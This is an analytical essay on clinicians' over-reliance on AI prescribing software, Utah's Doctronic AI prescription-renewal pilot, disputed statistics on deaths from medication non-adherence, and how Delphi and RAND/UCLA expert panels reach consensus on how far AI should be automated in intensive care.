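A doctor's review of software advice can add errors as well as remove them, because doctors sometimes reject correct advice. Whether review removes more errors than it adds depends on how often the software is wrong and how doctors respond to both good and bad advice.

Take 1,000 cases, each with exactly one right answer, and software that is wrong in 50 of them. (All the figures here are invented.) Clinicians accept 60% of the wrong advice, which leaves 30 errors. They reject the other 20 pieces of wrong advice, but in 30% of those cases they choose another wrong answer, which adds six errors. They also override 5% of the 950 correct recommendations. Since there is only one right answer, each of those 47.5 overrides is an error too. The team's error rate is therefore:

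0.05 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) + 0.95 × 0.05 = 8.35%

The software alone would have been wrong in 5% of cases. The clinicians corrected 14 of its mistakes but added 47.5 of their own.

The result changes if the clinicians are better at telling good advice from bad. If they accept 20% of the wrong advice and override 1% of the right advice, the error rate is 0.05 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3) + 0.95 × 0.01, or 3.15%. In every 1,000 decisions, they correct 28 of the software's mistakes and add 9.5 of their own.

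The table applies the same two patterns of review to software with different error rates.

| Errors by the software alone | Errors if clinicians accept 60% of wrong advice and override 5% of right advice | Errors if clinicians accept 20% of wrong advice and override 1% of right advice |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.4% | 9.6% |
| 5% | 8.35% | 3.15% |
| 1% | 5.67% | 1.43% |

Even the less careful clinicians improve the result slightly when the software is poor. But if the software is wrong in only 1% of cases, the careful ones also make the result worse, because they have few mistakes to correct and many chances to reject a right answer. In practice, clinicians would probably both override the software less and check it less as it improved.

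Some trials of diagnosis fit this pattern. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared doctors who could use a language model with doctors who had conventional resources. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), access to the model, GPT-4, did not significantly improve the doctors' reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone.

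The assumption of one right answer is too strict for much of prescribing. If the software recommends 100 mg and the doctor gives 90 mg, the patient may do equally well. The intensive care doctors who stopped 29% of safe doses were not necessarily wrong each time, since experts don't know the best dose for an individual patient with sepsis. An error rate also counts every mistake equally. Suppose each software mistake left uncorrected does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary override. The first team would then do less harm than the software alone despite making more errors, scoring 36 × 10 + 47.5, or about 408, against 50 × 10, or 500.

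A hospital needs to know how often its clinicians accept wrong advice, how often they reject right advice, and how serious each kind of error is.

### What reduces over-reliance

Telling people to be careful has rarely worked. Lyell and colleagues warned their students that the alerts could be wrong and gave them a reference to check, but most of them still followed false alerts. Their review of earlier work found that training about automation bias and prompts to verify the advice had little success. In the trial in Pakistan, doctors with 20 hours of training on language models were still misled by wrong recommendations. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped a little, but a hospital can't rely on a course to solve the problem. Doctors' attitudes also seem to matter less than one might expect. In the experiment with false patient labels, doctors who liked AI more,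 or thought the labels more reliable, did not treat patients significantly differently.

A more practical approach is to have clinicians decide before they see the advice. A doctor could enter an intended dose, and the software would then show its own. The doctor can then compare the two, and the hospital can measure how often the advice changes the decision. This step is not enough on its own, since the dermatology doctors who gave up right answers had already written them down. The intensive care doctors also set a dose first, and they stopped most of the extreme recommendations, but without a comparison group we can't tell how much setting a dose first helped. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs.

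Deciding before seeing the software's recommendation also uses up the time the software was supposed to save. That may be acceptable for a high-risk drug a doctor prescribes twice a week, but not for every routine order.

Explanations can reduce overreliance or make it worse. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that they do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. The intensive care simulation displayed four types of explanation, and doctors paid them no more attention when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe. However, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that explaining the reasoning behind a diagnosis helped doctors identify and correct the model's errors in radiology cases. An explanation is probably most useful when the doctor can check each step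 against the patient. For example, a doctor can easily check "The dose is lower because creatinine rose from 80 to 160 this morning", whereas a general statement that kidney disease requires caution could accompany almost any dose.

The most encouraging trial tested the effect of showing doctors how uncertain the advice is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint from June 2026, randomised 72 doctors with AI training to see advice from ChatGPT-5.1 with or without extra information about its reliability. Three of the six cases again contained deliberate errors. The extra information was the model's accuracy on a benchmark, an accuracy rating for the particular case, and a traffic light. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher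 than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This was a single trial with a wide interval, and it tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so either might account for most of the effect. Researchers had also inserted the errors, and other models may detect inserted errors more easily than a natural error that all the models would make, such as applying the ordinary potassium limit to a child with a rare disease. In that case the light would be green, and the doctor might check less than without it. Before installing such a display, a hospital should test whether the ratings fall when the software is wrong about that hospital's patients. The approach does fit the advice in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs.

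Another idea is to plant test errors among real recommendations, to keep clinicians alert and teach them what a mistake looks like. Lyell and colleagues list exposure to automation failures among the measures that had achieved little. Errors planted in live prescribing could also reach a patient, so the hospital would have to be certain of catching every one. Test errors could still be useful for measuring how often clinicians accept wrong recommendations, preferably in a copy of the system with imaginary patients. If clinicians accepted 20 of 100 planted errors, the true rate in such tests would probably be between about 13% and 29%. The rate in real use could be higher, because clinicians who know it is a test may check more carefully than usual.

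Software can also leave more of the work to the clinician. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) studied 18 American clinicians who each spent about eight hours labelling medical terms in patient notes. In one arrangement, the clinician selected a term and the software suggested ten possible labels for it. In another, the software had already selected and labelled some terms, and the clinician only had to accept, change or delete each one.

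The clinicians generally noticed when none of the ten labels fitted, and then searched for a better one. With the pre-filled version, they still corrected wrong labels, but they were slightly more reluctant to correct wrongly selected terms and added fewer terms that the software had missed. They did not notice this change and thought they had been thorough. Clinicians who were better at the task were no less prone to the change.

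The missing terms in the labelled notes closely resemble omission errors in prescribing, although labelling is a different task. If the software prepares a discharge prescription with eight drugs, the doctor may check all eight without considering whether a ninth is needed. One solution is to pre-fill routine details such as tablet strength but leave the choice of drug blank when a mistake would be serious. A trial of this design would need to count missing drugs as well as wrong ones, and measure how much longer prescribing takes.

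### Losing the skill itself

Automation bias affects what clinicians do while they have software to rely on. Deskilling is the loss of a skill that people no longer use because software does the work. It matters when the software is unavailable and when a clinician has to judge whether the software is right.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for growths that might become cancer. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published an observational study of Polish centres that had started using AI to highlight such growths on the screen. In examinations done without AI, doctors detected precancerous growths in a smaller share of patients after the centres introduced it than before. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop. The result still deserves attention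 because these doctors were already trained and the change appeared within months.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to prescribing. Finding a growth depends on continuous visual attention, and a doctor who expects the software to mark it may search the image less actively. Prescribing gives the doctor more time and involves several skills, some of which could fade without much harm. Few patients would benefit if doctors memorised every drug interaction or converted units by hand, as long as the software is always available and someone tests it.

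The most important skill for a hospital to preserve is recognising when a plausible order is wrong for the patient. Doctors need it to question a potassium dose or to notice that a "stable" patient has become too ill for a renewal. Doctors who approve software's orders all day may get less practice at this, because most of the orders are fine. Poorer judgement also makes verification harder, which could increase automation bias. In the earlier example, suppose that clinicians who have lost some skill accept 80% of wrong advice instead of 60%, and choose another wrong answer in half of the cases they reject. The team's error rate rises from 8.35% to 9.25%. The danger may be greater during a computer failure, when the same clinicians have to decide every case themselves.

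New doctors may never learn a skill that software has always performed for them. The students in the prescribing experiment had no long exposure to AI, yet without alerts they missed almost half of the dangerous drugs, so their unaided prescribing was already too weak to be a dependable backup. Teaching hospitals could have trainees write some prescriptions before the software's suggestions appear, which would also let supervisors see how they reason.

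There do not seem to be good long-term measurements of whether prescribing skill declines as software takes over more of the work. Hospitals could collect them by having prescribers work through a comparable set of imaginary cases each year without the software. To separate the effect of the software from ordinary forgetting, they would need to begin before installing it and include clinicians in departments that don't yet have it.

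## The arguments for and against prescribing without a clinician's approval

In January 2026, Utah allowed the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions using an AI chatbot. The pilot covers about 190 drugs for chronic conditions. In the first phase, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to a pharmacy, and in the next phase doctors would review renewals only afterwards. Most of the recent debate is about renewals like these, which are the easiest prescriptions to automate, so an objection that fails for renewals may still hold for first prescriptions.

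### Asking every patient the same questions

Software can ask every patient the same questions, which a doctor who approves 40 renewals between appointments is unlikely to do. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), which relaxed state rules so that the pilot could run, relies on this consistency in its plans for apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, drugs that reduce clotting. Before each renewal, the software would ask about signs of bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations, and any "yes" would send the case to a doctor.

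Suppose 100 patients who request a renewal have begun to bleed, and 80 of them would say so if asked. If hurried clinicians ask 60% of the time, they find 48 of these patients. Software that always asks finds all 80, provided its list contains the right questions and people answer a screen as fully as they would a person. If the list omits a warning sign, the software will miss every patient who has it, while clinicians will still catch some of them. But a company can correct a faulty list for everyone in a day, and nobody can change the habits of a thousand doctors that quickly.

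### Delayed renewals and the 125,000 deaths

A stronger claim is that automatic renewal saves lives because patients who can't get a renewal go without treatment. Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, accepts that many patients can't easily afford or reach an appointment, and that prescribers aren't paid for renewals that patients request by email. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy adds that new patients may wait weeks or months to see a doctor, and cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It also cites an estimate that not taking drugs as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States.

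The office's source for that figure is *Adherence and health care costs* (Iuga and McGuire, 2014), a review of earlier research that is mainly about costs. Katrina Firlik, a neurosurgeon who founded a company to improve adherence, tried to find the original study and describes her search in KevinMD's *The unstoppable momentum of a medical fact with no source* (2022). Each paper cited another, and the earliest source she could find was a federal report on deaths that did not mention non-adherence. Such reports rely on death certificates, where non-adherence is not an accepted cause of death. She used the figure in her pitch to investors anyway, partly because respected journals and competitors did. She has since stopped using it, though she suspects the real number is higher.

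The figure is older than that 2002 federal report. Packaging World's *Packaging an Rx for noncompliance?* (1995) attributes it to the Healthcare Compliance Packaging Council, a trade group, and applies it only to people who did not take their heart medicine properly. The Merck Manual's *Adherence to a Medication Regimen* also limits it to deaths from cardiovascular disorders. So the claim has widened from heart disease to all drugs, while the number has stayed the same for three decades. It remains unclear how anyone first calculated it.

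Other estimates don't confirm the figure of 125,000 deaths. *Health and Economic Burden of Poor Medication Adherence in the United States* attributes 37,000 deaths a year from coronary heart disease to poor adherence, or about 8% of the total, assuming that half of patients adhere poorly. If all 125,000 deaths were coronary, the share would be about 27%, although some would presumably be from strokes and other cardiovascular disease. Pharmacy Times' *Does nonadherence really cost the health care system 300 billion annually* reports an estimate of 275,689 deaths, but that figure covers all suboptimal drug therapy, of which non-adherence is only a part.

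Comparing patients who take their drugs with those who don't would exaggerate the drugs' benefit. In *The Benefits and Risks of Adherence to Medical Therapy*, Scialli, Saavedra and Fugh-Berman cite a meta-analysis of eight trials in which patients who took their placebo reliably had 44% lower mortality than those who did not. The placebo can't have saved them, so people who take their tablets probably look after themselves better in other ways. In another study they describe, 5.9% of diabetic patients with poor adherence died, compared with 4.0% of those with good adherence, a ratio of about 1.5. According to *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes*, women who took less than 80% of their placebo died at 1.56 times the rate of those who took more. The patient groups differed, but the similar ratios suggest that a gap like the one among diabetic patients could appear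 even if the drugs did nothing.

Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, argue that researchers can correct for such differences if they have recorded enough about a trial's patients. Nobody can check whether the 125,000 figure was corrected this way without knowing how it was calculated.

Faster renewal would also fix only some non-adherence. Neiman, Ruppar and colleagues (2017), in *CDC Grand Rounds*, report that patients never fill about one in five new prescriptions and take about half of the rest incorrectly. Iuga and McGuire cite a survey of 10,000 patients in which the most common reasons for missing medication were forgetting (24%), side effects (20%), cost (17%) and doubt that the drug would help much (14%). Faster renewal might help some of the patients who forget, but not those who miss medication because of side effects or doubt.

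If lapsed renewals caused 5% of deaths from non-adherence (an invented share), however, they would still cause 1,850 deaths a year by the coronary estimate, or 6,250 by the popular estimate of 125,000. Either number would be a good reason to speed up renewals, provided the drugs are still right for the patients. Scialli and colleagues cite trials of drugs meant to suppress abnormal heart rhythms, in which patients who took the drugs reliably had almost three times the odds of dying (odds ratio 2.90, 95% confidence interval 1.04 to 8.11). Doctronic's list included one such drug, flecainide, which Utah's policy office proposed removing in May 2026.

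### How carefully people review renewals now

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy argues that it is unfair to compare Doctronic's software with an ideal doctor. Clinicians covering for colleagues often approve requests from a queue without looking closely at recent test results. In most states, a pharmacist who can't reach the prescriber may dispense an emergency refill, which in Utah can be a 30-day supply or the quantity last dispensed. Telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients their clinicians have never treated. The office concludes that requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's full medical record would hold it to a higher standard than several existing services.

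The office admits there is little national data on how closely clinicians review each renewal. A quick approval is not always careless, because a doctor who has treated someone for ten years may need only a few seconds. The comparison with pharmacists is also weak. An emergency refill is a stopgap, and as Mello points out, dispensing a refill is different from renewing a prescription, which pharmacists generally may not do. Pharmacists also speak to the patient and may know their history. The office acknowledges such differences and calls the comparison "not a complete defense of the Doctronic model". Even if the comparison held completely, it would show only that the software is no worse than a practice that may itself need improvement.

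Utah's defense of the pilot also makes the next phase harder to justify. In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. State officials refused because a licensed physician was reviewing every refill decision, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*. If those reviews make the pilot safe, the state needs another reason to believe it will be safe without them. The best evidence would be how often the doctors changed the software's decisions and how often they were right to do so.

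Doctronic expects to move to fully automated refills soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). One argument for this is that if the doctor sees the same information as the software and applies the same rules, approval adds nothing but delay. But two people can read the same record differently, and a doctor who is uneasy about a request can call the patient and learn something new. However, the research on over-reliance suggests that doctors may not do this often after approving hundreds of sound renewals.

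The delay may also matter less than it seems. A two-day wait does no harm to a patient who has a week's supply left. For someone who has run out, software could issue a few days' supply immediately and leave the rest for a doctor to approve, much as pharmacists do with emergency refills.

### What a renewal without a clinician can miss

Utah's medical licensing board holds that renewing a prescription requires a clinician's judgement. Its letter, signed by a majority of members, reserves the oversight of refills for licensed practitioners "for critical safety and clinical reasons". KUER reports that several members objected at an earlier meeting that the company was refilling prescriptions without seeing patients. The underlying concern is that patients change, and that the end of a prescription gives a clinician a chance to notice. Sara Gerke, a law professor who wrote about the pilot with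 I. Glenn Cohen and Ravi Parikh in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, says in Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns* that clinicians need to be involved because "people's health changes all the time".

Suppose a woman was prescribed a proton pump inhibitor, which reduces stomach acid, to protect her stomach from a painkiller. She stopped the painkiller two years ago but still renews the inhibitor. The software confirms that she has a valid prescription and no side effects, then approves the renewal. A doctor who asked why she takes the drug would probably stop it. Software could ask too, but a company that sells fast renewals has little reason to look for prescriptions that should end.

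This argument fails if the doctor approves her request from a queue, because then nobody reassesses her treatment. A clinic could instead schedule reviews separately, so a late appointment would not interrupt treatment. But patients who no longer need a doctor to renew their drugs may skip those reviews. The clinic could withhold the drugs until they attend, but some would then go without them. Firlik describes patients who stopped taking their blood pressure drugs and later had severe bleeding in the brain.

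A clinician's approval also can't make up for information the clinician doesn't have. Doctronic relies on a dispensing record, which shows the drugs that pharmacies have supplied. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists what such a record can leave out, including falling kidney function, a pregnancy, or a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone taking an antidepressant. A hospital may also have stopped a drug whose prescription still appears active. The office concedes that this information matters most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

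It replies that Doctronic's list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, so a full record would add little for the remaining drugs. But the same memorandum proposes blood tests for patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic on the list, and requires current laboratory results before releasing some drugs that reduce clotting. The list evidently still includes drugs for which test results matter. Asking patients about their health helps, but someone with failing kidneys may not know it.

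The missing-information argument applies equally to a telehealth doctor who has only the dispensing record. It supports giving better data to whoever makes the decision, and it would be much weaker against software that had the full medical record. The office recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free telehealth appointment, but let them decline.

### Unusual patients, false answers and wider permissions

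Another worry is that software will treat everyone as an average patient. In *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (2026), a survey by Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues, one participant wrote, "Not everyone is the same." The researchers suggest that some participants misunderstand what AI can do, since a predictive model can use a great deal of information about one person. A renewal also keeps the dose that a clinician chose for that patient. But the model's training data may include very few similar people, as with the child with cystinosis. Gerke says it would be dangerous to include drugs that need individualised doses. Excluding those drugs and escalating unusual cases would address much of the medical concern, but some patients also want a person to consider their case.

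People may also learn which answers get them a drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy notes that clinicians may record suspected diversion, in which prescribed drugs go to someone else, but dispensing records lack such notes. Doctronic's system is a poor way to obtain drugs to sell because its list excludes controlled drugs, such as opioids, and the software checks the patient's identity and existing prescription.

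A more likely problem is a patient who needs the drug but lies to avoid an appointment. A man taking apixaban might deny having nosebleeds because he can't take a day off work. He could lie to a doctor too, but with software he might try different answers until it approves the prescription. The software should keep earlier answers and escalate the case if the answers change suspiciously. A first prescription is easier to get by lying, because there is no earlier prescription to verify.

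Gerke, Cohen and Parikh also warn that automated renewals could lead to automated first prescriptions. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz already imagines handing many routine tasks to the software, including ordering tests and analysing the results, according to ABC News. Utah's pilots moved on to first prescriptions in 2026, with doctors reviewing them in stages. A pilot that could never lead to wider use would have little point, but regulators may wrongly treat success at one task as evidence for another. Even 10,000 safe renewals would not show that software can diagnose a patient, because a clinician had already made each diagnosis.

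A permission can also widen less visibly if the company adds drugs, escalates fewer cases or replaces the underlying model. A regulator could limit each permission to a particular task, drug list and software version, and ask for new evidence when any of these changes. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, is not opposed to AI prescribing but wants it to meet standards similar to those for human doctors. It is sensible to make the tests similarly demanding, but the permission should be narrower than a medical licence, which lets a doctor do far more than the few tasks on which the software has been tested.

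### What patients say

Rossi and colleagues surveyed 1,185 American adults in June and July 2024 and published the results in November 2026. Each participant read six imaginary cases in which a doctor recommended care, such as a lung biopsy or a psychiatric evaluation for depression. The doctor made the recommendation alone, with a risk calculator or with AI.

Participants trusted the doctor alone most and the doctor with AI least. Compared with a doctor using a calculator, the odds of trusting the recommendation were 1.35 times as high for a doctor alone and 0.59 times as high for a doctor with AI. If 80 of 100 people who expressed an opinion trusted the doctor with the calculator, these odds ratios would mean that about 84 trusted the doctor alone and 70 trusted the doctor with AI.

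When asked their preference, however, participants most often chose the doctor with a calculator in five of the six cases. For depression, the doctor alone was the most common choice by a small margin. Only 18% to 21% preferred a doctor with AI, depending on the case. Participants were also slightly less likely to say they would follow a recommendation made with AI than one made with a calculator (odds ratio 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.99).

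The survey's definitions may have influenced the answers. Participants read that a risk calculator can easily explain its prediction because it uses simple maths, while AI cannot always explain the rules it used. In written comments, 25% raised concerns about the quality of doctors' decisions and 19% about AI's. One participant said doctors "will do what the pharma companies push them to do".

The survey did not cover AI acting without a doctor, or prescription renewals. If adding AI to a doctor's advice lowers trust, removing the doctor probably would not raise it. But people may accept a service they trust less if the alternative is a three-month wait, and renewing a familiar tablet is less frightening than deciding on a biopsy. A survey could give patients who need a renewal a realistic choice between an immediate automatic decision and a doctor's decision several days later.

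### What data could settle, and what they could not

Several of these disputes are about facts that researchers could measure.

| Disputed question | Useful evidence |
|---|---|
| How many patients go untreated because a renewal is late? | Pharmacy records that show gaps in treatment, with interviews about the reasons |
| Does a doctor's approval improve renewals? | Independent experts' ratings of every decision that doctors change, and of a sample they leave alone |
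| How much does a missing medical record matter? | Decisions on the same patients with and without the full record |
| Do patients stop seeing doctors once software renews their drugs? | Rates of check-ups and blood tests in randomised groups |
| Do people answer software honestly? | A comparison of their answers with later interviews and medical records |

Comparing rates of serious harm would take a much larger study. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 causes serious harm when doctors check only afterwards, and one in 2,000 when they check first. A randomised trial would need about 47,000 renewals in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Without randomisation, the people who choose an AI service may differ from those who see a doctor, as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges. Daniel Aaron, a law professor with a medical degree, told KUER that he sees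 flaws in Doctronic's data collection and wants the state to suspend and redesign the programme. If he is right, the pilot could run for years without answering these questions.

Even with perfect data, people would still disagree about some cases. Automatic renewal might prevent ten strokes among patients who would otherwise run out of their drugs, and cause two serious bleeds among patients whose treatment should have stopped. Someone who counts total harm would accept that exchange, but someone else might hold that a health service has a stronger duty not to cause harm than to prevent it, especially if different people bear the risk and receive the benefit. Whether automatic renewal is acceptable may also depend on the patient's alternatives, since a person with no doctor gives up less by using the software than one whose doctor would have reviewed the request carefully.

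People also disagree about whether individual physicians should be able to opt out of an automated renewal service. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, told the licensing board that they could not, because Utah's service was "direct-to-consumer" and the choice belonged to the patient. This policy respects the patient's independence, but a doctor who prescribed a drug with a particular plan in mind may not want someone else to extend the prescription without asking. The state would also have to decide who is liable if the renewal causes harm.

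Some people may believe that patients are owed a decision by another person who listens, can explain it and will take responsibility for it, even if software makes fewer mistakes. Evidence about error rates can't refute that belief. But a doctor who approves a request in five seconds without speaking to the patient gives them little of this, so people who hold this belief have more reason to ask for an appointment than for a doctor's signature on every renewal.

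## How expert panels reach consensus, and what they have concluded

Hospitals and regulators often lack trial evidence when they have to decide what software may do. One substitute is to ask a group of experts and measure how far they agree. In medicine this usually means a Delphi study, which is an anonymous survey repeated over several rounds, or the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, in which the experts also meet. The resulting percentages depend heavily on whom the organisers ask, how they word the questions and when they stop.

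### A Delphi study, step by step

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether software should renew blood pressure tablets without a clinician's approval. At an ordinary meeting, a junior pharmacist who has seen many bad renewals might say nothing if the head of cardiology speaks first. In a Delphi study, the experts answer separately and then see each other's answers without names.

The organisers first choose experts for their knowledge rather than by random sampling, so the result describes the views of this panel and not those of the whole profession. There is no agreed panel size. Bienefeld and colleagues, who used a Delphi panel in their study of intensive care, cite a recommended range of 10 to 35 members. Earlier panels have had from 10 to 1,000 members, according to Shawahna (2019), in *Merits, features, and desiderata to be considered when developing electronic health records*.

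The organisers then need items for the panel to rate. Traditionally, the experts supply these by answering open questions in the first round, but many studies now start from a prepared list. To find out what Palestinian hospitals should look for in electronic records with decision support, Shawahna searched the literature and interviewed 19 people in the field, which produced 122 items. Eleven clinicians and programmers tested the questionnaire before the panel saw it.

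The wording of an item can determine a panel's result in advance. Hardly anyone would reject "Software should renew drugs safely." A more useful item for the hospital would be "Software may renew amlodipine at the same dose for an adult with a blood pressure reading from the last six months, and a clinician checks the renewal within a week." An expert could disagree with this version and say which part is wrong.

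In the first round, each expert answers alone, preferably with reasons. The organisers tally the answers and send everyone the totals and the reasons, without names. In the next round, the experts answer again and may change their minds. A pharmacist's account of a bad prescription renewal may persuade a cardiologist who might never have heard it at a meeting. But an expert may also switch simply because the totals show that most people disagree.

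Before the first round, the organisers should set a consensus threshold, the share of panellists who must agree for the panel to count as agreeing. Many choose 70%, though the figure is arbitrary. They also need to decide whether to stop after a set number of rounds, when the answers settle, or as soon as the panel reaches the threshold. Stopping at the threshold makes agreement look firmer than it is, because the organisers keep asking while the panel disagrees but never check whether agreement would last another round.

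Experts also drop out between rounds. Suppose 13 of 20 experts favour automatic renewal in the first round, which is 65%. If five of the seven opponents don't come back, the same 13 make up 87% of those left, and the study reports a consensus although nobody has changed their mind.

### Ratings from 1 to 9

RAND, an American research organisation, developed the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method with the University of California, Los Angeles, in the mid-1980s to find out whether patients were having operations they didn't need or missing ones they did. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) explains that trials often don't exist or don't cover the variety of patients doctors see. The method therefore combines a review of the evidence with experts' judgement of very specific cases. A treatment is "appropriate" if its expected health benefit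 exceeds its expected harm by enough to make it worth doing, regardless of cost.

Each expert rates each case from 1 to 9. A 1 means the harms greatly outweigh the benefits, a 9 means the reverse, and a 5 means the two are about equal or the expert can't judge. The experts first rate the cases at home, then meet for a day or two with a moderator. Each receives a sheet showing the whole panel's ratings beside their own. After discussing the cases, they rate them again individually, and the moderator does not press them to agree.

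The meeting can reveal that two experts are thinking of different patients. One may rate automatic renewal of a blood pressure drug 8, imagining a woman who had a blood test last month, while another rates it 2, imagining a man no doctor has seen for three years. The panel can then split the case in two and rate each part. An anonymous survey might never uncover the misunderstanding. But a meeting also lets the head of cardiology dominate again, and Fitch and colleagues suggest that moderators avoid eye contact with overbearing members.

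The organisers classify a case as appropriate if its median rating is 7 to 9, uncertain if it is 4 to 6, and inappropriate if it is 1 to 3. If the experts disagree too much, the case is uncertain whatever the median. A panel with an even number of members can have a median of 6.5, which most organisers count as appropriate. Fitch and colleagues acknowledge that this convention favours doing the procedure. When a panel rates whether software should renew a drug, the convention therefore favours automated renewal.

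To test for disagreement, the organisers find the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings, which mark off the middle 40% of the panel. The panel disagrees if the spread between them is too large:

spread > 2.35 + 1.5 × (distance of the midpoint from 5)

| 30th percentile | 70th percentile | Spread | Midpoint | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 2.35 | Disagreement |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3.85 | Disagreement |
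| 5 | 9 | 4 | 7 | 5.35 | No disagreement |
| 7 | 9 | 2 | 8 | 6.85 | No disagreement |

Three of these panels have the same spread of 4 points. When it runs from 3 to 7, some experts advise against the treatment and others recommend it. When it runs from 5 to 9, they range from neutral to strongly in favour, so the formula allows a wider spread. The case with percentiles of 2 and 6 comes from *Worked example of the RAND appropriateness method*, in which 28 ratings had a median of 2. The median alone would have counted as a clear rejection, but the spread narrowly exceeded the limit, so the result was "no consensus".

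Some organisers instead count how many experts gave low and high ratings. Under the rule in *Definitions of measurement of agreement for different panel sizes*, a panel of 11 to 13 experts disagrees if at least four rate the case from 1 to 3 and at least four rate it from 7 to 9.

Both tests can miss a worried minority. Suppose eight of 11 experts rate automatic renewal of a drug 9 and the other three rate it 1. The median is 9, and neither the formula nor the head count finds disagreement, so the method classifies the renewal as appropriate. A Delphi study with a 70% threshold would also report consensus, at 72.7%. Yet more than a quarter of the panel thinks the harms greatly outweigh the benefits. The hospital would need to read those three experts' reasons, since they may be the only ones on the panel who have seen the drug harm a patient.

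A panel could rate automatic renewal "appropriate" for some patients without implying that any hospital has to provide it. Fitch and colleagues reserve "necessary" for care that it would be wrong not to offer.

### Six intensive care tasks

Bienefeld and colleagues asked a Delphi panel how much of a clinician's work AI should take over. The first author had watched intensive care staff for 30 morning shifts of 8.5 hours each. From these observations and hospital documents, the researchers identified six core tasks, including prescribing medication or treatment. They then invited 20 experts in health data science, and 19 accepted. Some were university professors and others worked for makers of health technology. They came from the Americas, Europe, the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region, but none were from China or Africa.

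For each task, the experts chose the level of automation, from 1 to 4, that seemed best suited to safe and effective work given what is technically feasible. They also said whether AI should be used for the task at all, considering social and ethical concerns. They explained their choices in writing and saw the group's votes and reasons before each new round. The researchers defined consensus as more than 70% agreement and stopped after the third round, when every task had reached it.

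| Task | Level with most votes | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Said AI should be used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring patient data | 4 (AI works without human input) | 63.6% | 63.6% | 72.7% | 92% |
| Documenting clinical information | 3 (AI could work alone, but people make it more reliable) | 90.1% | 90.1% | 90.1% | 100% |
| Analysing medical data | 3 | 81.8% | 90.1% | 100% | 92% |
| Prescribing medication or treatment | 2 (AI assists, and people are always needed) | 81.8% | 90.1% | 90.1% | 92% |
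| Making a diagnosis | 2 | 81.8% | 90.1% | 90.1% | 53% |
| Interacting with patients | 1 (AI adds little) | 90.1% | 90.1% | 90.1% | 0% |

Only monitoring reached full automation. One expert compared it to weather forecasting, where computers handle far more data than a person can, and said that nobody can watch a patient's readings all the time. Another wanted people to stay involved to catch obvious mistakes. A third said that patients would not die if the system sometimes failed. That is hard to accept in intensive care, where a missed fall in blood pressure can kill within minutes. The third expert may have assumed that nurses would still be watching, but at level 4 they step in only when there is a problem.

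On prescribing, one expert accepted that algorithms had become extremely accurate but said that "a medical professional should always review and approve the suggestions" because mistakes are so serious. This argument is stronger if the reviewer usually catches the mistakes. The experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that reviewers do, at least when the software is normally right and its errors are subtle.

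Another expert argued that AI would never be ready to prescribe alone because AI tools "don't take legal liability for the decisions", which fall to the physician. Under present law, that is a sensible reason for a doctor to insist on the final say, but it is not evidence that a doctor's approval improves the prescription. If a legislature made the manufacturer liable for a wrong dose, the argument would no longer hold, even though the software would be no more accurate.

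The one expert who still favored level 3 for prescribing thought the software did not always need human oversight. They expected such systems to enter medicine gradually, as self-driving cars are entering traffic, and thought a well-designed one could deal with problems before they became serious. But they opposed relying on AI for diagnosis while data scientists still struggle with bias and transparency. These positions are compatible because a prescription can follow a diagnosis that a doctor has already made.

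Diagnosis divided the panel most. Almost all the experts thought that AI could assist with it, but 47% said that it should not. Some worried about bias and about AI taking away the work at the core of a doctor's identity. All the experts opposed using AI to interact with patients, mainly because they thought that care requires human empathy. A chatbot that renews prescriptions has to decide about a drug, which this panel wanted people to lead, and question patients, which it did not want AI to do at all. But the panel was considering critically ill patients and their families, and might have felt differently about someone renewing a prescription for blood pressure tablets.

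Intensive care differs from ordinary prescribing in other ways that limit how widely the result applies. The patients are unstable, and a doctor is nearby day and night, so asking for approval takes little time. The panel also gave one rating to everything from adjusting an infusion to starting a new treatment. An expert who would let software adjust propofol every few seconds, but never let it start chemotherapy, had to choose one level for both.

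### What the clinicians said

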